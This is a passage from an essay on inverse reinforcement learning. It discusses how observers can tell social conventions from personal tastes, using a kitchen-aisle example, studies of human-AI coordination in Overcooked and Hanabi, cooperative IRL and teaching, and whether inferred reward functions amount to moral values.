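A cook may keep to the right of a narrow aisle without accepting any rule and without fearing anyone's reproach, because everyone in that kitchen keeps right. David Lewis's account of convention explains why this is a difficult case for IRL. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a pattern of behaviour in a recurring situation is a convention in a group if:

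- everyone follows it and expects everyone else to follow it;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that everyone follow it, provided that at least all but one do;
- some incompatible pattern exists that everyone would prefer to follow on the same terms.

All this must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

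People who keep right and people who keep left can therefore have exactly the same preferences, since they all want to match each other. An observer who knew every reward in the kitchen would still not know which side people walk on. In game theory, both patterns are equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change. Which one a group follows depends on what its members expect of each other.

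### The narrow aisle

Suppose two cooks enter the aisle from opposite ends, each round a blind corner, and have to pick a side before they can see each other. If both keep to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass and each gains 1. Otherwise they block each other and gain nothing. For a cook who expects a fraction p of partners to keep right, keeping right is worth p and keeping left is worth 1 − p, so

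Q(right) − Q(left) = 2p − 1

If p is 0.9, the gap is 0.8. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 4, the cook then keeps right 96 per cent of the time.

An observer who models only this cook cannot represent the cook's expectation about partners. If the features describe only the cook's own steps, the best explanation is a taste for the right-hand side worth 0.8, which also predicts 96 per cent. The two explanations make different predictions if the cook moves to a kitchen where only 10 per cent of partners keep right. Once the cook knows this, the gap becomes −0.8, and someone following a convention keeps right 4 per cent of the time, while someone with a taste for the right still does so 96 per cent of the time.

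A cook can also have a bit of both. If w is the gain from matching and t is the taste for the right, the gap is w(2p − 1) + t:

| Gain from matching, w | Taste for the right, t | Keeps right if 90% of partners do | If 50% do | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 96% | 50% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 96% | 83% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 96% | 96% | 96% |

Adding a feature for blocked aisles doesn't solve the problem in the first kitchen, because keeping right and getting through go together there, and the observer learns only that 0.8w + t = 0.8. To separate the two, the observer needs to see the cook with partners who have different habits, just as it needed a change of partner to measure altruism.

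The rewards don't determine where a whole kitchen settles, either. Suppose that every cook has w = 1, t = 0 and β = 4, and that their expectations are correct. The fraction who keep right must then satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−4(2p − 1)))

This equation has three solutions, at about 98, 50 and 2 per cent. The middle one is unstable, because even a slight majority on one side gives everyone a reason to join it. The same reward function can therefore lead to opposite conventions in different kitchens.

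### Same reward, different habits

Two players who want the same thing can still get in each other's way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of Overcooked with five kitchen layouts. Every soup earned both players 20 points. Some of their AI agents learned by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, and others by practising with a population of agents. A third kind practised with a model of a human player, a neural network that copied people's moves. The researchers had about 16 games between people for each layout and trained this model on half of them.

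They then paired the agents with 60 people recruited online. Each person played all five layouts with one kind of agent. The agent that had practised with the human model scored higher than the other two in three layouts and about as well as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant.

In one layout, the players move around a ring. For any given part of the task, the agents that had never practised with a human model usually relied on everyone going clockwise, or everyone going anticlockwise. People had no such preference, so the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. The agent trained with the human model kept to the shorter route when fetching soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions. These are informal observations, and conventions don't explain the whole difference in scores. Agents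 trained by self-play also play as if their partner were as good as they are, and people are slower.

People don't all follow the same convention in this layout. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents there with 25 people and reports that the best one, which had trained with several different conventions, scored higher than an expert human partner did. One of those conventions worked well in only half of the situations where the conventions called for different moves, so the agent needed the others too.

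An agent that is prepared for many conventions can still miss a personal preference. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, even though doing so takes many extra moves. An agent that has practised only with efficient onion cooks spoils this player's soup, even if those cooks followed many different conventions.

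### Twenty observations

If the reward is known, a few observations can be enough to identify a group's convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, assume that a newcomer knows the reward and that the group has already settled into some equilibrium. In principle, the newcomer could list all the equilibria and pick the one that makes the observed actions most probable:

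maximise Σ log πᵢ(s, a), where each policy πᵢ is a best response to the others

The sum runs over the observed actions of every member i. Because this is too slow for complex games, Lerer and Peysakhovich instead train agents by self-play and give them an extra incentive to match the observed actions.

In one test, ten simulated drivers moved around a grid, earning 1 point for reaching a destination and losing 5 for hitting each other. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and a driver from one kind of group did worse when placed in the other. A new driver could learn the group's side with 20 observed actions, two from each member, but copying those actions without practising the game was not enough to learn to drive.

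The aisle example shows why so little data can be enough. Suppose a newcomer knows that about 98 per cent of cooks keep to the same side, but not which side. After seeing one cook keep right, the newcomer should put the probability that the next cook will do the same at 96 per cent. A newcomer who started out thinking every value of p equally likely would put it at only 67 per cent.

Another test used a version of the stag hunt, a game about whether to take a risk on a partner. Two agents could each collect plants worth 1, or step on a stag together and get 5 each. Agents trained only by self-play never learned to hunt together, because hunting gives no reward while the partner is still bad at it. The researchers then used altered rewards to train other agents to hunt. Agents whose training included a moderate number of observations of these hunters often learned to hunt together. Hunting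 together and foraging are both equilibria under the original rewards, so an observer who ignored what the agents expected of each other could conclude from watching foragers that they don't want the stag.

All these groups were made up of software agents, and Lerer and Peysakhovich's method needs the reward that IRL is supposed to find. It also needs the group to have already settled on a convention. Cooks in a new kitchen who are still bumping into each other may not have one yet.

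### Separating the task from the partner

With several partners to observe, an agent can start to separate what the task requires from what a particular partner does. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, assume that if every partner acts in the same way in some state, the task probably leaves only one good option. If partners differ, the state probably has several good options and each partner has settled on one. Their agent has a task module g, which it uses with everyone, and a separate module hᵢ for each partner i:

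πᵢ(a | s) = g(a | s) × hᵢ(a | z) / Z

Here πᵢ is the agent's own policy with partner i, z is the task module's summary of the state, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training penalises any difference between g and the average of the agent's policies across all partners. If half the agent's partners keep right in the aisle and half keep left, g learns to treat the two sides equally, and each partner module learns which side its partner keeps to. When a new partner arrives, the agent starts with its existing g and a new partner module, and trains both.

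This is useful only if people keep their conventions when the task changes, so Shih and colleagues tested 23 pairs of people. The partners, who sat in separate rooms and could not talk, each chose one of four options and scored a point if both chose the same good one. After five tries at each of three problems, they got three new problems. One had the same two good options as an earlier problem, and another had a new combination of good options. On their first try, pairs did much better with the familiar combination than with the new one.

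So people carry a convention into a new task with the same partner. The result also suggests that many pairs had settled on a particular option, because a general rule such as "take the leftmost good option" would have worked equally well on both problems. An observer who had seen only the first task couldn't have known whether a pair was following a general rule or had settled on a particular option.

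However, a partner module learns everything that distinguishes one partner from another, including personal taste. It would represent a cook who prefers the right-hand side the same way as a cook who has got used to keeping right with this agent. An observer can tell them apart only by seeing what each cook does with a different partner.

Another approach is to mix people from different groups and measure how much worse they do. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines conventions in this way. Let J(π, π′) be the average score when policies π and π′ play together. If they belong to the same convention, then

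J(π, π′) ≥ min( J(π, π), J(π′, π′) ) − ε

and if they belong to different conventions, then

J(π, π′) ≤ min( J(π, π), J(π′, π′) ) − δ

where ε is a small loss and δ a larger one. Two cooks who each keep right 96 per cent of the time get past each other in 92 per cent of encounters. If one of them meets a cook who keeps left 96 per cent of the time, they get past each other in only 8 per cent. By this definition, keeping right and keeping left are different conventions, although each works equally well within its own group.

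Two groups with stubborn and opposite tastes would produce the same numbers, so the test detects incompatible habits but doesn't explain them. A later version of *ConventionPlay* allows a policy to belong to more than one convention, because some agents adapt to whichever convention their partner follows. In the aisle, that willingness to adapt distinguishes someone following a convention from someone acting on taste.

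### AI partners in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently focused mostly on building agents that cope with any convention, rather than agents that identify which convention a person follows. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, build on a 2025 finding that self-play produces better partners for people if the agent practises in many different kitchens. They found that agents trained this way still form conventions. In the ring layout, some tended to start clockwise and others anticlockwise.

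Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a new agent with a varied population of these partners, again in many kitchens. They tested it with 73 people in two layouts not used in training. It scored higher on average than five other agents, and participants rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. Its internal state contained information about its partner's skill, but not about the partner's more specific intentions.

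Large language models have made even faster progress. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave several models two hours to write a program that could play a cooperative game with strangers. The models could test each program only against copies of itself. In one layout of Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game, players have to establish a convention while they play. Self-play agents from separate training runs scored −30 together in this layout, while programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote in separate sessions scored 218.

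They also ran tests with Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must give each other hints. The best players' hints depend heavily on convention. One earlier AI system scored 24.12 with a copy of itself but only 5.19 with a program that follows a set of conventions popular among human players. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87 with that partner. When the model also received a written description of the conventions, its programs scored 20.25, close to the 21.05 the partner scores with a copy of itself. The description made no clear difference with other bots, which had learned from records of human games (18.17 with it and 19.34 without). Knowing one group's conventions may not help much with another group.

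These results show that an agent can follow a convention without inferring anyone's reward, and that a description in words can be a very efficient way to learn a convention. But the partners in these tests were programs, and Chirra and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world.

### Which side to pass on

Engineers have used IRL to teach robots how to move among people. Kim and Pineau, in *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted robots to respect pedestrians' comfort zones. *Learning Early Social Maneuvers for Enhanced Social Navigation* (2024) describes IRL as widely used for this purpose, and gives not walking between members of a group as another example of social competence. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement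 Learning* (2025) is a more recent attempt.

In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues include the passing side as an explicit feature of their model. They apply maximum-entropy IRL to the joint path of everyone in an encounter. Other features are costs such as travel time, acceleration and closeness to other people, and a path becomes exponentially less likely as the weighted total of its features rises. The same rule covers choices between distinct routes, including which side to pass on and whether to walk through a group. To measure the passing side, the model adds up the angle through which the line between two people turns as they pass. When they meet head-on, the line makes half a turn, which counts as +π if they pass on the right and −π if they pass on the left. The model counts this angle once for each person,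 so the totals are 2π and −2π. If nothing else favours either side, a weight of −0.25 makes passing on the right exp(0.25 × 4π) ≈ 23 times as likely as passing on the left, which is a probability of 96 per cent.

Kretzschmar and colleagues say their model can learn "cultural preferences of passing on a specific side". It improves on a model of one person by predicting what everyone in the encounter will do together. But it still represents the side as a weight in its cost function, with no variable for what people expect. If engineers moved the robot to a building where people pass on the left 96 per cent of the time, the model would still use the old weight and predict 96 per cent on the right. If the robot and the people it met picked sides without watching each other, they would block each other in about 92 per cent of encounters. Lerer and Peysakhovich's simulated drivers had this problem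 when they joined a group that drove on the other side.

The error is easy to fix if the engineers know which weight to change. Suppose the robot considers only two values for that weight, the old one (−0.25) and its opposite (+0.25). After two people have passed on the left, +0.25 is more than 500 times as likely as −0.25.

It is harder to know which of the other weights to change. The penalty for a longer walk is probably similar everywhere, but the distance people keep from each other may be partly conventional. Engineers can't tell from a recording of one building, but with recordings from several they could keep the weights that stay the same and relearn those that vary, much as Shih and colleagues' agent reuses its task module. Even then, a weight might vary because one building has wider corridors rather than different conventions.

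How a feature is described also affects whether its weight applies elsewhere. Ziebart and colleagues' model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh included different kinds of turn. Americans drive on the right, so a left turn usually means crossing oncoming traffic. A penalty on left turns would be wrong in London, where right turns cross the traffic. A penalty on crossing oncoming traffic could apply in both cities if the model also included which side people drive on.

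### What the observer has to model

To detect a convention, the observer therefore needs to model three things: the person's reward, their beliefs about what others will do, and how people work out which of the possible patterns their group follows (equilibrium selection). In the aisle, the reward includes both the gain from matching and any preference for one side.

A newcomer's beliefs about what partners will do can be mistaken for a taste. Suppose a cook moves from a kitchen where nine of the last ten partners kept right to one where only one partner in ten does, and treats encounters in both kitchens as a single record. On the first evening, the cook will keep right almost every time, exactly like someone with a taste for the right. After ten encounters in the new kitchen, the cook has seen ten partners keep right and ten keep left across both kitchens, and no longer favours either side.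 After 40, the cook keeps right about 13 per cent of the time. But a cook with 1,000 earlier encounters in the same proportions would need another 1,000 to become indifferent, and for months would look like someone with a taste for the right.

Real people would probably adapt much faster, because they know that a different kitchen may have a different convention. Suppose the experienced cook thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the new kitchen keeps right, but knows that in any settled kitchen about 98 per cent of cooks keep to the same side. After meeting a single partner who keeps left, the cook lowers that estimate to about 16 per cent, and the cook's own chance of keeping right falls from 96 to 7 per cent. An observer who left equilibrium selection out of the model might mistake this sudden change in behaviour for a change in what the cook wants.

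The observer has to estimate the three parts together, so an error in one can distort the estimate of another. Wu and colleagues' estimates of helpfulness, for example, changed with the beliefs they assumed. In the aisle, if the cook expects 90 per cent of partners to keep right but the observer thinks the cook expects only 50 per cent, the observer will infer a taste for keeping right that the cook doesn't have.

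Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals to treat being a convention as a matter of degree. For example, a kitchen might have settled on keeping right partly because it works slightly better when most cooks carry pans in their right hand. Tyler Burge argues that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, as in an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language. An observer who watched only that society would see no behaviour suggesting that other languages were possible.

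Margaret Gilbert's objection is a bigger problem for anyone who infers conventions from behaviour. She argues that a group can have a convention that hardly anyone follows any more, such as sending a thank-you note after a dinner party. A kitchen might have a convention of calling out "behind" when carrying a hot pan past someone, even though most of the cooks no longer do it. A recording of the cooks would contain little trace of the convention, but any of them could say what they are supposed to do.

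## How much do experiments, teaching and questions add to watching?

A machine that works in the kitchen can do more than watch. It can ask the cooks why hardly anyone calls out "behind", and it can change the situation to see how they respond. The cooks can also teach it, if they know it is learning.

### When the person wants the machine to learn

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Both act, see each other's actions and receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, their actions and a parameter θ representing what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each of its possible values. Because they share the reward, the robot does well only if the person gets what they want. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the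 morning, it makes coffee for them but doesn't come to want coffee itself.

In this game, the person may do better by teaching than by acting as they otherwise would. In one example, the person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and it expects the person to make whatever is worth most right now. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are very slightly better:

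| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 and gets 4.10 more from the robot. This is worth doing whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). The robot wrongly infers that θ is 0.5, but still makes the right things.

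Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people guiding a robot around a grid, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. People who weren't teaching went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. When they were teaching, they also visited other good spots, and the robot did better afterwards. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a faster way to solve such games, and teaching appeared in the solutions to larger ones too. But these solutions describe what ideal players would do, and real people might teach badly or not at all.

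### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens if a robot is wrong about whether someone is teaching it. In their example, a robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass, and sees a person take the pavement. Someone who doesn't mind grass and isn't teaching would take the pavement half the time, so a robot that started at even odds should now put the probability that grass is allowed at 33 per cent. A teacher who didn't mind grass would have walked on it to show that it was allowed. A robot that expects teaching will therefore become certain that grass is forbidden, which is too strong a conclusion if the person was only crossing the park. A robot that doesn't realise it is being taught makes a milder mistake, because it only learns less than it could.

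Milli and Dragan proved that this holds in any game where both players get the same reward. Let H₀ be a person acting normally and R₀ the robot that responds best to H₀. Let H₁ be a person who teaches R₀, and R₁ the robot that responds best to H₁. Writing U for the reward they share,

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer two inequalities hold because the robot that responds best to a person does at least as well with that person as any other robot. The middle one holds because H₁ teaches R₀ at least as well as H₀ does. So a robot that wrongly expects teaching (the last term) never does better than one that wrongly expects ordinary behaviour (the second term).

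They tested this on data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected for *Showing versus Doing*, a 2016 paper that treats demonstrations as communication. Sixty people walked through grids of coloured tiles, where each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points. Some were told that another person would learn from their route and that they would also receive the learner's points. These participants were more likely to visit several safe colours, and sometimes looped over safe tiles just to show that the tiles were safe.

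As the theorem predicts, a robot that expected teaching but worked with people who weren't teaching did worse than a robot that expected ordinary behaviour but worked with people who were. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching was slightly less accurate than the one that didn't, though the difference wasn't significant. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of these people better than the ordinary model did. In simulations, that mixture reduced the robot's accuracy to 90 per cent, which explains only part of the loss, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

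A more accurate model of people may not fix this. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse for inferring rewards. It can gain accuracy on actions that already make the reward obvious, while mispredicting the ambiguous ones that the robot needs help interpreting.

### People on their best behaviour

A cook may also pass onions to impress someone. Suppose a cook passes 20 times in 100 on an ordinary evening and 60 times in 100 when the head chef is watching. At β = 1, the gap in value between passing and not passing rises from −1.39 to +0.41, so the head chef's presence adds about 1.8 to the value of passing. An observer who saw only the evening with the head chef would infer that the cook likes sharing.

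In cooperative IRL, the person and the robot share a reward, so the person gains nothing by misleading the robot. It therefore doesn't cover a cook who wants a good report and could gain by misleading the robot. The people in the tile experiment changed their behaviour for an audience, but the experimenters paid them to inform that audience, so we can't use it to estimate how much of a person's apparent generosity is for show.

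A researcher could estimate the effect of an audience without a hidden camera by recording every evening and telling the cooks in advance which recordings the head chef will see. Choosing those evenings at random would rule out other systematic differences between them and the rest. This would measure only the effect of being watched by the head chef, since the cooks would still know that the researcher was watching every evening.

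People's behaviour when watched can also be evidence of their values. The busy cook who shares gladly but notices a waiting colleague only a quarter of the time might notice more often with the head chef in the room, and would then behave more in line with what they value.

### Choosing the situation

The observer learned more from a second kitchen when it happened to differ from the first in the right way, but a machine could create such a difference itself. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) studies a machine that is the person's partner, so each new policy it adopts gives the person a new environment. Before each round, the machine commits to a policy, which the person sees and responds to. The machine then updates its estimate of the reward they share.

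They proved that if the machine can produce any transition probabilities and the person responds perfectly, there is always some partner policy for which the person's response determines the reward up to scale and an added constant. But the right policy depends on the reward, which the machine doesn't know, so in a single round it can only check whether a guess is correct. The theorem also requires the machine to see the person's whole policy and to have more control over the environment than any colleague has in a kitchen.

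Their practical algorithm picks a reward function that fits every response so far, acts on it and checks whether the person's next response rules it out. In one test, a simulated person knew where three prizes lay in a 7 × 7 grid of locked rooms, and the machine could open two doors at a time. After a few rounds, the machine cooperated much better than one that had learned only from the person's response to its first policy. This was also true when the simulated person made occasional mistakes.

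With Villin and Dimitrakakis, the same lead researcher also studied a machine that chooses the environment directly. The method in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) looks for the layout where its current beliefs would serve it worst. For each layout, it calculates

shortfall = the minimum over plans of the average over rewards of (best possible value − the plan's value)

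where the average gives more weight to more probable rewards. Suppose a robot thinks a cook is equally likely to want clean bowls by the stove or by the sink, with a reward of 1 for the right place. If something blocks the sink, putting the bowls by the stove is as good as any other plan under either reward, so the shortfall is 0. If both places are open, every plan is wrong half the time and the shortfall is 0.5. The robot should open both and watch where the cook puts the bowls.

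After watching a simulated expert in three mazes, the method found all three goals and most of the squares to avoid. Learning from one fixed maze failed because the expert only ever went to the nearest goal. Learning from random mazes also failed, partly because some had no way through.

The results were more mixed on harder tasks. In the table, 0 is the score of random behaviour and 100 is the expert's. Each method learned from 50 demonstrations, and the scores come from environments that it had never seen:

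| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying the expert's moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with continuous movement | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopping robot | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| Running robot | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimming robot | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Learning from several environments usually worked clearly better than learning from one. Choosing the environments carefully helped in only two of the four tasks. For the swimming robot, simple copying did better than every method that inferred a reward.

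The experts in these studies were all programs. *CRED* (2026), which combines designed environments with questions about which behaviour people prefer, includes a study with 25 people. In a tabletop task, the median correlation between the inferred and true rewards was 0.97, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two alternatives. The researchers knew the true reward only because their task instructions defined it, so the participants were expressing the researchers' preferences.

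### A test for the passed onion

The same idea can help separate taste, care and reciprocity in the kitchen. Suppose three cooks each pass 20 of every 100 onions to a colleague who always helps them and values an onion at 2. The first acts on taste alone, with a reward of −1.39 for passing. The other two dislike passing more (−2.39), but one has an unconditional altruism level of 0.5, and the other has that level only towards people who have recently helped.

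The experimenter can change how much the colleague needs onions, by giving them a larger order, and whether the colleague helps. The altruism model then predicts these passes in 100 chances:

| Colleague's behaviour | Worth of an onion to the colleague | Taste | Care | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Helps | 4 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Doesn't help | 2 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Doesn't help | 4 | 20 | 40 | 8 |

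The most useful evening is the last, when the colleague is in greater need and has stopped helping, because the three cooks then behave differently from one another. Real cooks probably act from a mix of taste, care and reciprocity. The experimenter would need at least three of the four evenings to estimate these three unknowns, and could use the remaining one to check the model.

This test cannot distinguish a cook who follows a rule of passing every fifth onion from one who acts on taste. The colleague must also seem free to help, because a cook who knew that the experimenter had told the colleague to stop would see no unkindness to respond to. A robot could run the test itself by changing its own behaviour, but the cook may not care about a robot or feel any obligation to it.

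### Adding words to behaviour

Asking the cook would be much quicker. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use questions to tell indifference from inattention in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. Someone shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee, and the cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. Their model gives each feature its own β, and the demonstrations look the same whether the feature's weight or its β is close to 0.

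The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, and uses a language model to discard those that are probably irrelevant. It then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with a physical robot, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than after no guidance or after only watching the robot. A similar question could help with the busy cook. If the cook began to share after a robot mentioned the waiting colleague, that would suggest the cook hadn't noticed the colleague before, but it could also mean the cook wanted to look considerate.

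In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows two movements and asks which is better, focusing on the unclear features and naming them. In a study with 12 people, targeting the questions and naming the feature each improved the inferred reward, and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest, but the researchers had told participants what to aim for. In simulations with one unclear feature, naming it helped at first, but the estimate later got worse because the answers gave no information about how to balance that feature against the others. That balance is the main thing to find out when the aim is to learn how someone weighs their values.

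An algorithm can also learn from instructions what to ignore. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads an instruction such as "stay away from my laptop" and marks which parts of the state matter. Training then penalises the reward function for changing when the other parts change. An earlier method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match its performance. The earlier method also received the instructions, so the gain came from how *Masked IRL* used them. When the instruction was only "stay away" or "table", the language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path to work out the full meaning, and succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time.

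The best evidence comparing choices alone with choices plus words comes from Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*. They asked 450 people which of two actions in a moral dilemma was "more ethical or understandable", and 449 others which of two films they would rather watch. A language model had listed reasons for choosing each option and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as moral integrity and social harmony. Each person's 20 choices determined their weights on these dimensions. Some participants also saw what the model inferred from each choice, and could accept each inference, remove it or change its strength.

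| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones, choices only | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Accepting or removing inferences as well | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Changing the strength of inferences as well | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The gains in the lower two rows are measured against named dimensions with choices only. So a good list of candidate values helped more than the participants' own comments on it. The comments helped most after only a few choices, and less as choices accumulated. This is good evidence that a language model can propose features that people's choices then support. But the participants were judging dilemmas on a screen, and nobody checked how they behave in real ones.

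Language models can propose rules in the same way. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses one to write reward functions as readable code and improve them by comparison with an expert's behaviour. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers programs that can include conventions about the order of steps. It tests each program by planning with it and comparing the result with what the person did.

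This could help with the cook who takes turns, because the observer would have far fewer candidates to test than if it tried arbitrary memories. If a language model suggested 20 plausible rules, and each wrong rule had an even chance of predicting each choice, the chance that any wrong rule would fit 20 choices by luck would be about 1 in 50,000. But the model might never suggest a rule that is used in only one kitchen.

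### The price of asking

Answering questions can be less tiring than giving demonstrations. In Merker and colleagues' comparison of two groups of 12, people rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8 out of 100, against 31.7 for moving the robot's arm by hand. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, which was not a significant difference. Most of that gap disappeared without the physical demand rating, so questions mainly save physical effort. The onion test would take several evenings.

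People's answers may also be wrong. In the film study, participants who accepted or removed inferences clearly preferred the resulting description of their tastes, although it predicted their choices no better. Someone's agreement with a description is therefore weak evidence that they act on it. Suppose 90 per cent of cooks who share out of fairness would give that as their reason, but so would 60 per cent of those who share for other reasons. Hearing that answer would raise the probability that a cook shares out of fairness only from 50 to 60 per cent. The answer is still useful as a hypothesis to test, because a cook who shares out of fairness should share more when a colleague has been left with less than their part of the work.

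Asking for reasons also creates a record that is easier to misuse than a video of someone chopping. A cook can correct mistakes in a list of their values, but a manager can also read it to learn what the cook thinks about fairness or authority. A cook who knows this has a reason to give safe answers. Experiments have a similar problem with consent. Suppose a colleague stops helping so that the experimenter can see whether the cook still shares. A cook who was told the plan knows which response looks generous, but one who wasn't told hasn't agreed to the test.

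## Is an inferred reward function a moral value?

Suppose the cook agrees to every test and the tests work perfectly. The observer then has a reward function and a model of the cook's mistakes that together correctly predict what the cook will do in any kitchen, with any colleague, whether or not anyone is watching. The function gives positive weight to passing onions to an idle colleague. The cook may value fairness, or the weight may only summarise how the cook behaves. Economists and philosophers debated much the same problem before anyone used IRL.

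### Preference as a summary of choices

In economics, revealed preference theory holds that a person who picks x when they could have had y has revealed a preference for x. Their utility is then any set of numbers that ranks x above y. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) objected that these definitions make it almost impossible for people to act against their own interests. An egoist and an altruist both maximise their own utility if each chooses consistently. Sen called this a "remarkably mute theory" because it explains behaviour by preferences and then defines preferences by behaviour.

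Someone who picks x over y today and y over x tomorrow contradicts the theory, although Sen pointed out that such a person may have changed their tastes or may like variety. A Boltzmann model is even harder to refute in a single kitchen, because it allows for inconsistent choices and can fit a reward function to any mixture of actions. It can fail only when the same reward function is used to predict behaviour elsewhere. So an observer whose predictions hold in every kitchen has found a real regularity in the cook's behaviour, which the definitions alone could not establish.

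Sen also argued, as early as *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (Sen, 1973), that economists could not learn everything they wanted to know from choices alone. Relying only on choices ignores other sources of information about what people prefer and what is good for them. It also assumes too much about what a choice shows, because a choice can be a compromise between several considerations, and the person's own welfare may be only one of them.

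The earlier paper made this point with the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooks who share a grill can illustrate it. Suppose each cleaning gives both cooks 2 units of reward but takes 3 from the cleaner. Whatever the other does, a cook loses 1 by cleaning, but if both clean, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and if neither does, each gets 0. If both always clean, an observer could infer that each cook enjoys cleaning enough to make up for the loss. But the cooks may dislike cleaning and have adopted a code of acting as if they enjoyed it, which leaves both better off by their real preferences. A reward function that predicts the cleaning would then describe the code.

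### A promise kept at a cost

The usual defence is that preferences don't have to be selfish. People can prefer that others do well, or prefer to keep their own word, and a reward function can include both. Suppose a cook has promised to work a colleague's Saturday shift, and then a friend offers the cook a concert ticket. The concert is worth 5 to the cook and the shift only 1, but the cook works the shift.

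Sen distinguished two kinds of motive that could explain this. Sympathy is concern for other people that affects one's own welfare, as when someone is upset by a colleague's distress. Commitment is choosing an option one expects to be worse for oneself than another available option, for instance on principle. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, describes sympathy as the less "seditious" of the two for orthodox rational choice theory, since someone who acts on it can still be maximising their own welfare. The cook might also want to avoid feeling guilty.

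| Why the cook keeps the promise | Cook's welfare if they work | Cook's welfare at the concert |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy: the colleague's relief is worth 6 to the cook | 7 | 5 |
| Guilt: breaking the promise would cost the cook 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Commitment: the promise counts for 6 in the decision but not in the cook's welfare | 1 | 5 |

In all three cases, working has a reward 2 higher than going to the concert when the cook decides, so at β = 1 the cook would keep such a promise 88 times in 100. The three motives would lead to different choices in other situations. If somebody else could work the shift, the sympathetic cook would go to the concert, because the colleague would be just as relieved. The guilty cook would go if a pill could take away the guilt. The committed cook would work in both cases, unless the colleague released them from the promise. A reward function with the right features,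 including a record of the promise in the state, could predict all these choices, so the defence works as an account of choice.

Problems arise when someone uses the reward function to judge what is good for the cook. The reward values that predict the committed cook's decision give working a gain of 2, but working lowers the cook's welfare by 4. An assistant that aimed to improve the cook's welfare might leave the promise out of Saturday's reminders, while one that aimed to do what the cook would choose would put it at the top. Many economists would be content to stop treating reward as a measure of welfare, but this is harder for AI researchers if they want a machine to maximise the inferred reward on somebody's behalf.

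Villin and Dimitrakakis's altruism model has a similar difficulty. A cook who keeps promises no matter how little this helps the colleague would appear in the model to have a personal taste for keeping them.

### Choices that no single number can rank

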